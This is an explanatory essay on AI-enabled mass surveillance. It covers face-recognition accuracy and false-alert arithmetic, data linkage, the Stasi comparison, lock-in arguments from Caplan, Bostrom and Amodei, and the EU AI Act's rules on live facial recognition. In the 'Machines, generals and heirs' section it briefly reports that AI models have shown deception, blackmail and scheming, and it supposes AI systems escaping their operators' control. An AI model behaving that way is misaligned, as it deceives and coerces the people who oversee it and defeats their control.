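# AI-enabled mass surveillance: a grave danger to some governments, a public-security tool to others

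## What is AI-enabled mass surveillance, and what does AI change?

AI-enabled mass surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to collect or analyse data on whole populations or crowds, without prior suspicion of each person. The data may be faces on a street camera, number plates, phone locations, medical files or private messages. States kept watch on their people long before computers existed, but they needed staff to do it. A camera or a telephone tap yields far more material than a police force can look through, and the material is close to useless until someone reviews it. The main change AI brings is that software now does much of this reviewing.

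Governments disagree about AI-enabled mass surveillance. The European Union restricts several AI surveillance tools by law because it considers them a threat to fundamental rights. China uses them in ordinary policing, and Britain is expanding its use of live face recognition while its ministers consult on a law to govern it.

Targeted surveillance begins with a suspicion about a particular person. The police usually obtain authorisation, then tap that person's phone or follow their car. In practice, the line between mass and targeted surveillance can be unclear. Police may use a face-recognition camera to look for one wanted man, but the camera has to scan everyone who walks past, including people who are not under suspicion.

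Face recognition comes in two basic forms. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a face with one stored record to confirm a claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner looks at the screen. Remote biometric identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a face or other bodily feature with a database of many people, at a distance and without the person's active involvement. Identification has more chances for error, since a system that compares each passer-by with ten thousand records has ten thousand chances to make a false match.

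Identification can be live or retrospective. A live system checks faces as people pass a camera and must raise any alarm within seconds. A retrospective search, often run after a crime, takes a face from a recording and returns a ranked list of the closest matches for a trained operator to review. British police ran more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on their national database in late 2025, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), and thirteen forces had used live recognition by then. Some officers also carry a phone app that lets them photograph a person they have stopped and search for the face on the spot.

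### How a live system finds a face

The official guidance for police in England and Wales, the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, divides the process into six stages. Before the cameras start, the police assemble a watchlist, a list of people the system will search for. The software converts each photograph on the list into a template, a string of numbers that represents the features of the face. A camera on a van or a lamppost then films people as they walk along a stretch of pavement.

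Next, the software detects the faces in each frame of video and converts each one into a template of the same kind as those on the watchlist. Modern systems learn this conversion from huge collections of photographs, so that pictures of the same person produce more similar numbers than pictures of different people. The software then calculates a similarity score between the new template and each one on the watchlist.

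A similarity score is a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, called the threshold. If a score is above the threshold, the system alerts a nearby officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. If no score is above it, British guidance requires the software to delete the passer-by's template immediately. Police must delete the data from a false alert, a match that names the wrong person, within 31 days.

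Errors occur at every stage. A person on the watchlist can walk past behind someone taller, so the camera never gets a usable picture. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, sent volunteers and actors past police cameras in London and Cardiff and found that the system recognised 83% of those under 20, compared with 90% of everyone older. The under-18s had all come on the busiest day, and Mansfield attributed the gap partly to age and partly to the crowd hiding shorter people from the cameras.

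### The arithmetic of false alerts

If 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist, a system that finds 90% of listed people will raise 18 correct alerts and miss two people. If it also raises a false alert for 1 in every 1,000 of the 99,980 people not on the list, officers will receive about 100 false alerts, so about 85% of the roughly 118 alerts will be wrong. If the false-alert rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be about 10 false alerts, and nearly two in three alerts would be right.

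The first result follows from how rare wanted people are, not from bad software. If 200 listed people had been in the same crowd, the system would have raised 180 correct alerts and the same 100 or so false ones.

There are two ways to get from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Better software can do it without losing any suspects. Raising the threshold also does it, but at a price, because a blurred or half-turned picture of a wanted man gets a low score too. Here is an imaginary system at three settings, with the same crowd and the same 20 listed people:

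| Threshold | Listed people found | Listed people missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | about 100 |
| Middle | 18 | 2 | about 10 |
| High | 14 | 6 | about 1 |

The right setting depends on the purpose of the search. A police force hunting for someone who has threatened to kill may well accept a hundred false alerts rather than miss him. The same choice would be harder to defend in a search for people who missed a court date.

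Real systems have improved considerably. Mansfield reports that earlier versions of the software he tested had a detection rate of about 72% and a false-alert rate of about 1 in 1,000, close to the rates in the worked example. The version he tested in 2022 detected 89% of listed people and gave a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 passers-by, using a watchlist of 10,000 faces. In a crowd of 100,000 that included 20 listed people, it would produce about 18 correct alerts and 17 false ones, so about half the alerts would still be wrong. These rates come from tests, and results in police deployments may differ.

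The length of the watchlist matters as much as the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which covers a rival product run on the same footage, gives a false-alert rate of about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 faces on the list and about 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. As long as the rates stay small, false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list, while the share of listed people found hardly changes. At 180,000 faces the rate would be about 1 in 570, or some 175 false alerts in the crowd of 100,000. The same software may therefore be wrong far more often in a network meant to identify everybody than in a police van with a short list.

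The threshold also affects how evenly false alerts fall across groups. At a setting of 55, which some police deployments have used, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups or between men and women. At 50, with the longer list, it did find a significant difference, and the false-alert rate for the worst-affected group rose above 1 in 1,000. At 61 and higher, the test produced no false alerts. Mansfield saw a similar pattern in the other product, where Black volunteers set off more false alerts than white or Asian volunteers once the threshold dropped below the default.

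College of Policing guidance suggests keeping false alerts under 1 in 1,000 in most operations. As the worked example shows, a force could almost meet that standard and still send officers after a hundred wrong people in a day. How much a false alert matters depends on how the officer checks it. The passer-by is barely affected if the officer glances at two photographs and goes no further, but more so if the alert leads to a street search.

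### Joining separate records

A face match gives the police a name and a place, but much of the power of surveillance comes from linking that name to other records. Most people have records in dozens of databases that nobody designed to work together, such as those of clinics, electricity companies and vehicle registries. To join two databases, an analyst needs a key that appears in both, such as an identity number, a phone number or a number plate. Software can then collect all of a person's linked records into one profile and update it whenever a new entry arrives. Face recognition makes the face another such key, and people cannot easily avoid showing their faces in public.

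*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in use under different kinds of government, several of which work this way. The most thorough is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. It combines biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority, and also draws on databases of second-hand cars. In Moscow, the Sfera system began as a way to pay metro fares by facial recognition. It has access to passport and local government databases, and police later used it to detain protesters. The American company Flock Safety has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, with links to state and federal police databases.

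A system can combine surveillance data without sophisticated methods. Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found the Xinjiang platform uses advanced computer vision to gather its data but fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain. Combining data also doesn't correct errors in it. American police databases are often out of date, and a camera that reads a number plate perfectly will still send officers after the wrong driver if the record for that plate is outdated.

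Commercial data extends the method to people who think they are anonymous. The journalist Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, gives the example of someone who once used an anonymous X account to sign in to a delivery service. That login tied the account to a name and perhaps a home address, and federal agencies in the United States can legally buy such data.

### Software that reads

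Messages, conversations and posts were for a long time the hardest material to process in bulk. A computer could search them for a word, but people can plan a demonstration without writing "demonstration", for example by agreeing to meet at the usual place on Saturday and asking somebody to bring the banner. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can usually identify what such a message is about. It can also summarise a year of someone's correspondence, translate it, or sort a million posts by their attitude to the government. Other software has to transcribe speech before a language model can process it in this way.

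When Edward Snowden leaked documents from the American National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, its director wanted to "collect it all", but the agency could not analyse that much data in real time. When Congress asked for successes, the NSA could point to one donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of the leak, argues that language models close the gap between collection and analysis because they can pull scattered sources together and analyse them as they arrive.

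AI surveillance of text also produces false alerts. If a model reads ten million messages and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, the police receive 10,000 innocent messages. Checking them adds work for a state that cares about accuracy, but the errors may not matter to one that mostly wants to frighten people.

As of 2026, live face recognition, retrospective search, number-plate networks and joined police databases are all in daily use. A single system that combines all such tools is still a projection. Ball opens with a scene in which the American government infiltrates protest groups with AI personas, matches the members to their real names, and has cameras ready to pick them out when they reach the street. He calls the scene hypothetical but says all the technology for it already exists and is widely used. He seems right about the individual technologies, but it is harder to know from outside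 whether an agency could make them work together reliably. A national network of linked cameras that follows one person from town to town is also a projection. A claimant raised that possibility in a court case against South Wales Police, and the College of Policing's guidance does not cover such tracking.

### What the Stasi needed people for

Communist East Germany is the usual example of a state that tried to watch everyone before AI. By 1988 its Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German authority that kept the Stasi's files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the population as 16 million. The Stasi therefore had one full-time employee for every 176 inhabitants, or one for every 57 if unofficial collaborators are included.

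The Stasi could not read all the post, even with 2,192 officers in its mail department in October 1989. The Stasi archive's online collection, Stasi-Mediathek, describes the work as slow and manual. Staff in postal uniforms sorted letters against boards of names and addresses. Couriers took the suspicious ones to Stasi premises, where others steamed them open, copied them and resealed them, usually within twelve hours. The department also kept a card index of who wrote to whom and added details from the police register of residents, doing by hand what software now does by joining databases.

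By the 1980s the Stasi had machines to open and close envelopes, though people still had to read the letters. The Leipzig office could in theory process up to 1,000 letters a shift, but Münkel (2015), in *Staatssicherheit*, a collection of essays by historians of the Stasi, records that it lacked the staff to run the equipment and evaluate the contents. The shortage was worse for telephone surveillance. In the late 1980s the Stasi could tap at most 4,000 calls at once, and the department for domestic calls had just over 1,000 staff. Even if all of them had listened at the same time, about three-quarters of those calls would have had no listener.

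This is the labour that transcription software and language models can take over. Sania and colleagues describe a dramatic reduction in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale, which is easy to believe for reading and listening. But the whole Stasi payroll overstates the saving, because many of those 91,015 people guarded buildings, interrogated prisoners or spied abroad, and software can't make arrests. Software could replace only some of the informers' work. They sat in pubs and at family parties because people hid their real opinions everywhere else, and a language model can only read what a device has recorded. However, a good deal of the kind of conversation East Germans had in pubs now passes through phones.

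Some human work remains by design, especially checking what the software proposes, but that checking can shrink too. One of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to pick out suspected militants as targets. The military says its analysts verified each target against international law and its own directives. According to investigative reports, they spent about 20 seconds on each, long enough to confirm the target was male.

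## Why do some people count AI surveillance among catastrophic risks?

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm that is very severe, very widespread and hard or impossible to reverse. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are the usual examples. Some people include AI surveillance because they worry about lock-in, in which a political order becomes so secure that no revolt, reform or succession can end it. Individual errors, such as a police officer stopping the wrong man because of a false alert, are too small in scale to qualify.

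Their argument has five steps:

1. Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse.
2. Opponents of a ruler need to communicate in private before they can organise.
3. AI can do the work of the people who might refuse, and it can expose the private communication.
4. With both protections, a regime could last indefinitely.
5. The permanent loss of political freedom would be comparable to other catastrophes.

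The conclusion depends on all five steps. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance.

### From Caplan to Amodei

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) asks whether a totalitarian government could become permanent. He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. He writes that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, though they used most of their brutality to change how people behaved and needed only a small part of it to keep power.

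Most of these governments did not keep their extreme form for long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In a 2005 preview of his chapter, published on the economics site Econlib, Caplan asks whether this short lifespan was inherent or accidental. If it was inherent, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk, but if it was accidental, future dictators could learn from these failures and stay in power.

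Caplan himself thinks that how long a regime lasts depends on succession. Dictators die, and their heirs may not believe in the cause. Foreign rivals make this worse, because a government that wants to keep up with them has to let its future leaders see the outside world, and what those leaders see demoralises them. He therefore thinks the most dangerous technology is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the most dangerous political development is movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

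Later writers focus on AI. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, names outside competition, internal resistance and succession as the forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes, and describes how AI might overcome each of them. A state with much better AI could dominate its rivals, surveillance and lie detection could break up resistance early, and an AI system could keep pursuing a dictator's goals after his death. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on a possible period of extremely fast AI-driven progress, adds that a regime could make AI supporters permanently loyal much more easily than human ones.

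Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest account of the surveillance itself in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that autocracies today can only be as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will allow, and that powerful AI would remove this limit. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

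Amodei thinks such a system could probably break into any computer in the world and make sense of all the electronic communications it found. It might then produce a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. A man who never mentions politics in his messages could end up on the list because his friends, reading and the subjects he avoids resemble those of known critics. The state could find small pockets of disloyalty and crush them before they grew.

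### How often do people refuse?

The totalitarian governments of the last century found enough people willing to kill on an enormous scale. If human conscience did not stop them, a dictator might gain little by replacing humans with machines. Human oversight of present-day AI systems can be similarly weak. Sania and colleagues found that operators often fail to follow the rules, to the point where oversight means nothing, and they list this among the features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies as well as autocracies. In an extreme case, Israeli analysts reportedly spent twenty seconds on each target.

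But refusal matters most in a crisis. The Stasi knew a great deal about the East German government's opponents, but in the autumn of 1989 huge crowds marched in Leipzig and Berlin, the security forces did not fire on them, and the regime fell. Armed drones would have fired on command. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

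The East German case also suggests that surveillance alone is not enough for lock-in. A ruler with a perfect list of dissenters still needs somebody to arrest them, so the lock-in argument depends on automated force as well as automated surveillance. Automated surveillance is much further along than automated force. Amodei himself says that drone warfare has arrived but is not yet fully autonomous.

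### Hiding from the system, and misleading it

People have always found ways around surveillance. They can encrypt their messages, leave their phones at home or talk on a walk in the woods. 80,000 Hours accepts that new technology may also help resistance movements by making information easier to share. And some revolts need little planning, since a sudden rise in the price of bread can bring thousands of people into the street within a day.

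Encryption protects a message only while it travels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), points out that a state with enough cameras would not need to break codes, because it could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record all public conversations without violating the Constitution, and that AI could infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. Leaving a phone at home may not help much either in a country where almost everyone carries one, because going without one is unusual.

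Surveillance also changes the data it collects, which is a harder problem. Bostrom expects that people who believe everything they say is on record will become guarded and conventional. If everyone praises the president, the president learns nothing from praise. The system Amodei describes is supposed to get around this by inferring what people have not said. But it would have to learn from dissenters the state has already caught, who may differ from those who are good at hiding. The state would also find it hard to discover its mistakes, since someone wrongly suspected of planning something cannot easily prove their innocence.

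False alerts would also be a problem for a government that used AI to find its opponents. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 50,000 are determined opponents of the government. A model that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will list 45,000 opponents and about 500,000 other people. If the government punished everyone on the list, about eleven in twelve of those punished would not be determined opponents, and their families would have a reason to hate the government.

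That list is good enough for a ruler who mainly wants to frighten people, but not for one who wants to know what the country really thinks. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that AI would let dictators understand their people, but weaker against the claim that AI would stop people organising. To break up a group, the police only have to notice that the same twelve people keep meeting, without knowing what any of them believes.

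### Machines, generals and heirs

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), by contrast, predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Secret police can enforce loyalty by threatening an officer's career or family, but a program has nothing to lose, so such threats won't work on an AI system that starts to behave in ways the regime did not intend. The paper also predicts that AI will leave many citizens redundant and angry.

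An earlier part of Amodei's own essay supports the point about loyalty. He reports that AI models have shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and compares training them to growing something rather than building it. A dictator would have the same trouble with them as everybody else. This is a good reason to doubt that AI soldiers would be reliable, but it applies less to surveillance, because software can sort messages for the police without commanding anything. And even if an AI system escaped a dictator's control, the public might not gain power.

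A ruler also has to fear the people close to him. AI may reduce the number of police officers and clerks he needs, but somebody still has to run the system, and that person becomes very powerful. A security chief who controls the list of suspects can add a rival or leave out his own friends. A smaller staff means fewer people who could betray the ruler, but each could do more damage.

Writing on Econlib (2010), Caplan blames the Soviet collapse on half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev, who were not ruthless enough to hold on to power. He thinks Stalin would have murdered a few million people and survived. This is a guess about one country, and it leaves out a great deal, including the Soviet economy. But if such regimes do tend to fall because of their own leaders, a dictator has less need to read the whole nation's messages. He could concentrate on a few thousand senior officials, which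 is much easier. Even then, he would learn what they were doing now. That may not reveal what they would do if they came to power, because a loyal official of 40 can become a reformer at 55, perhaps without expecting to.

Some rulers have tried to avoid the problem of succession by extending their lives. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of dollars of state money on research that reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink. A dictator could instead put the army, the police and the surveillance network under an AI system instructed to keep things as they are, and error-correcting techniques could prevent those instructions from changing over time.

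This is the most speculative part of the argument. The dictator would have to trust the system completely, and his colleagues would have to leave it running after his death, when they would have the most to gain from switching it off. North Korea may be a more useful guide. By 80,000 Hours' count, the Kim family had ruled for 76 years, through two successions and without advanced AI. It is only one country, but it shows that a very repressive government can outlast its founder.

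### How long, and how bad?

Some people hope that a balance of power between countries with advanced AI would prevent permanent dictatorship, because even a regime that was safe from its own people could lose to a foreign rival. Amodei replies that the world could split into autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. No bloc could conquer the others, but each could repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to defend itself with.

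This reply deals with conquest but not with Caplan's point about comparison. If even one bloc stayed free and prosperous, officials in the others would know about it, and some would want the same. Lock-in everywhere would require all the blocs to be repressive, or the repressive ones to keep out almost all news of the rest. Amodei argues that democracies might not stay free, because AI tools need so few operators that an elected government could get around the safeguards that normally keep its army and intelligence agencies from turning on the public.

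Whether a permanent dictatorship would count as a catastrophe depends partly on its reach. Bostrom sets his threshold for the devastation of civilisation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. A permanent dictatorship in one medium-sized country might cause neither. When 80,000 Hours writes of a fate as bad as extinction or worse, it means a regime that controls all or much of the world and leaves millions or billions of people with little hope of recovery. The comparison with extinction rests mainly on how long the regime would last. A secure dictatorship might kill fewer people than Stalin did, but later generations could never remove it.

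The few published estimates are low. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, which is about half a per cent per century if spread evenly. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism at less than 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are informed guesses, and they cover every route to such a regime, including some in which surveillance plays little part. Caplan adds that readers who fear for their own future because of his chapter are taking him too seriously. People who work on extreme risks usually reason that a risk of half a per cent per century could still deserve attention if the loss were permanent and worldwide.

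These warnings concern systems more capable than those now in use. Amodei says the surveillance he describes would be on a scale unknown today, even in China. The Xinjiang platform still works by fairly simple rules and depends on police to make the arrests. AI may soon be able to read and draw inferences as well as the warnings assume, because language models are improving fast. But a government would also need microphones, cameras and access to private devices almost everywhere, and putting those in place takes years and a lot of money.

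### The case for watching everyone

Concern about extreme risks can also support surveillance. Bostrom made the best-known argument for surveillance on these grounds. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. Real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret or ban glass, metal and batteries for long, so sooner or later somebody would use it.

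According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which generalises from this case, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has a limited ability to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. A few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this and can't be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

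The threat of punishment won't deter someone who can destroy a city and does not mind dying. The state would have to catch that person during the preparations, which would mean watching everyone. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which each citizen wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of global economic output, and that the savings from reduced ordinary crime might pay for it.

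Such a system would also make mistakes. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, there would be strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If the world had 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that number, the system could wrongly pick out no more than 1 person in 10,000.

Bostrom also argues that waiting for proof of the danger could be fatal, because a surveillance network of this kind would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only days or hours of warning. One option is to build the network early and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for use by anyone who gained control of it. A partial safeguard would be to design the system so that it could operate only if several independent bodies agreed.

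He claims that the possibility of a black ball is a reason in favour of mass surveillance, which people should weigh against the danger of despotism, but he does not conclude that governments should adopt it. He offers no overall judgement in the paper, and he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Caplan weighs the same considerations differently. He is particularly frightened that exaggerated fears of doomsday might become the excuse for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian.

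The case for universal surveillance depends on a technology emerging that is extremely destructive and available to almost anyone. Bostrom leaves open whether one will. For biological weapons, the most likely candidate, he lists much narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having only a few, closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These would require monitoring only a few thousand specialists. If the dangerous materials were as common as glass and batteries, such measures would fail, and the argument for watching everyone would be much stronger. Amodei, who also ranks biological attack among the gravest dangers of AI, wants preventive safeguards against it but rejects domestic mass surveillance as entirely illegitimate.

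### Who uses the language of catastrophe?

The lock-in argument comes mainly from researchers, along with a careers-advice organisation and the head of an AI company. None of them speaks for a government, but this does not show that officials reject the idea. Few people work on the problem, even among those who study extreme risks. 80,000 Hours knows of nobody who works only on stable totalitarianism, although many organisations work on human rights and the defence of democracy.

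Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, so his essay is not a neutral assessment. His company supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and he recommends in the essay that nobody sell advanced chips to China, where some of his company's competitors are based. His argument may still be right, and he does include AI companies among the possible threats.

European law places some surveillance tools in a category of "unacceptable risk" because they can violate fundamental rights, even if they affect only one person. The term sounds similar to "catastrophic risk", but a legislator can accept this objection without believing that any regime will become permanent. Amodei wants governments to go further and establish an international taboo on the worst uses of powerful AI. He would treat some large-scale surveillance with it as a crime against humanity.

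## What does the European Union's ban on live facial recognition forbid, and what does it allow?

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans all uses in the top category, "unacceptable risk". High-risk uses, the next category down, remain legal if the supplier and the user meet certain duties, such as testing the system, keeping records and having a trained person oversee it. Most everyday AI faces light duties or none.

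The Act puts live face recognition by the police in its top category. According to the Act's preamble, the technology can make a large part of the population feel constantly watched and discourage people from joining demonstrations. Errors in the software may also affect some age or ethnic groups more than others. Because a live system produces results immediately, officers have little chance to check them before acting.

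### What counts as live recognition

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act has forbidden police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says the ban applies only when every element of this definition is present.

Remote identification includes systems that recognise people by their voice or the way they walk. Verification is not remote identification, so the ban does not apply to unlocking a phone with a face.

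"Real-time" means that the system captures the face, compares it and identifies the person without significant delay. Police cannot get around the ban by adding a short pause. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, says that whether a delay is significant must be judged case by case, but that it is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. Identifying someone after ten minutes might therefore count as real-time at a three-hour rally but as retrospective at the exit of a busy station. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law's wording means.

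A publicly accessible space is any physical place that an undetermined number of people can enter, regardless of who owns it or whether entry requires a ticket. Shops and stadiums count, but prisons, border controls and websites do not. Law enforcement includes preventing and investigating crime and protecting public security, whether the police do this work or others do it on their behalf.

The ban forbids only the use of live recognition. A European company may still develop and sell such a system, and the police may own one, since the same equipment can often search recordings too.

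### Three exceptions and a long procedure

Police may use live recognition for three purposes:

1. to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
2. to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
3. to find or identify a person suspected of a crime on a list of 16, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

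The list includes murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking. Shoplifting is not on it, and neither is attending a banned demonstration.

Even for these purposes, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, although the Future of Privacy Forum says this limit does not apply to terrorist threats. They must also limit where and when they use it. These rules would make it hard to run a British-style deployment, in which a van scans a high street for thousands of people on a list.

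Police can use these exceptions only after their member state passes a law specifying which ones apply, for which crimes, and who will authorise each search. A member state can allow less than the Act does, or nothing at all, so a search may be legal in one country and illegal in another. The German state of Hesse, for example, added live recognition to its police law in December 2024, and its police began using it near Frankfurt's main station in July 2025.

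The police must then assess how the system could affect fundamental rights, including how often they will use it, which groups it will affect, what harm it could do and how people will supervise it. They must also enter the system in an EU database. Each use needs advance permission from a judge or an independent authority, who must find the search necessary and proportionate. In an emergency the police can start first and request permission within 24 hours, but if the answer is no, they must stop and delete everything they collected.

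Officers cannot arrest someone just because the software produced a match. Two trained people must separately confirm it, though a country can waive the second check by law if it considers that check disproportionate. After each use, the police notify two national regulators, which report to the Commission every year.

The ban on live facial recognition does not bind all EU countries equally. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans on police use rest on the data-protection article of the EU treaties, while the other bans rest on the internal-market article. Denmark has an opt-out from police rules based on the data-protection article, so the ban on live recognition does not bind Danish police. Ireland has a partial opt-out.

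### How Parliament lost the full ban

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already banned live police recognition, with exceptions much like today's. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a negotiating position that removed every exception and limited retrospective identification to serious crimes, with a court's permission. National governments wanted to keep live recognition for their police, and Parliament gave up the full ban in the final negotiations that December.

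Parliament did get a narrower version of the Commission's text. The draft had allowed searches for suspects in 32 kinds of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the final law cut this to 16 kinds and raised the threshold to four years. Parliament also got more practices banned. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission had proposed to ban only manipulative techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live recognition. The final Act had eight bans, and several of the additions concern surveillance.

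One prohibition covers AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. The obvious target is Clearview AI, an American company that gathered billions of photographs from the web and sells searches of them to police. Data-protection authorities had already acted against it under older law, including fines of €30.5 million in the Netherlands and €20 million in Italy. But the prohibition does not apply to photographs that states already hold, and a database of passports and driving licences may cover almost every adult in a country.

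The European Union's *Article 5* (2024) also forbids biometric categorisation, which means sorting individuals by their bodily features, when it is used to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. For example, a camera system used to infer which passers-by were gay would be illegal. Police may still sort biometric data they have lawfully acquired.

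The Act also bans predicting solely from a profile or personality assessment that someone will commit a crime. Police could not use a program that marked a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts, but they could use one that helped them assess his role in a burglary where they had found his fingerprints. The word "solely" leaves a lot of room for systems between these two, because a supplier can add a few facts about past offences to one that still relies mostly on the profile.

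### Four cases

The first exception covers, for example, police using live facial recognition at a railway station to look for an abducted girl. If the country has an enabling law and the police have already assessed and registered their system, they can start at once and apply to a judge within 24 hours. They can search for the girl, but not for everyone they want to arrest.

False alerts would hardly be a problem with only one face on the watchlist. Scaling down the rates the National Physical Laboratory measured gives about one false alert per 100 million passers-by, so the police could lower the match threshold a long way to avoid missing her. In a country without an enabling law, however, the search would be illegal. Some countries treat the search for a missing person as an administrative matter, which falls under ordinary data-protection law instead of the ban, but that would not cover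 an abduction, which is plainly a crime.

Suppose the police film a demonstration on Saturday and compare the faces with a database on Sunday. This search is retrospective, which the Act classes as high-risk but does not ban. Such searches must be linked to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person, so police could look for a man who threw a bottle but not search simply to name everyone who was there. They would need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption is wide, since police often search recordings to identify an unknown suspect.

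These rules do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the duties for high-risk biometric systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Public authorities that use systems already on the market by then may have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. The amendment did not change the surveillance bans, but it added two unrelated bans, on AI-generated sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material.

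In December 2026, police need a national law, an assessment and a judge's approval to look for one face live. To search a recording of a whole crowd, they have to satisfy only the older law, mainly a 2016 EU directive on police data. The directive limits biometric identification to cases where it is strictly necessary and has a basis in law, but it leaves much to national courts.

The distinction between live and retrospective searches makes sense as a way to prevent mistakes, because police who work from recordings have time to check a match. It is harder to justify as a way to reduce fear of surveillance, since someone deciding whether to join a march may not care whether the police will identify them that afternoon or the next morning.

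A shop that scans its customers for known thieves is running live, remote identification in a publicly accessible space. The ban does not apply if the shop is acting for itself, but it would if the shop ran the search on behalf of the police. The shop must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which forbids using biometric data to identify people unless a specific exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but a thief is unlikely to give it. In 2021 the Spanish data-protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over cameras that looked for people whom courts had barred from its shops. The Dutch authority, in its case against Clearview, likewise rejected fighting crime as a sufficient reason. In practice, a shop may find live recognition harder to justify than the police would, even though the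 ban is aimed at the police.

An intelligence agency could scan the same shoppers for foreign spies without meeting any of these requirements. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The agency must still obey its own country's law and the European Convention on Human Rights, but it does not have to register the system under the Act or report its searches.

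The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for national security, so if the police borrow the agency's system to find a burglar, the Act applies to that search. The Court of Justice has also held, in cases about communications data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Both limits are hard to enforce because outsiders may never learn that a search took place.

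### Hungary and the Pride marches

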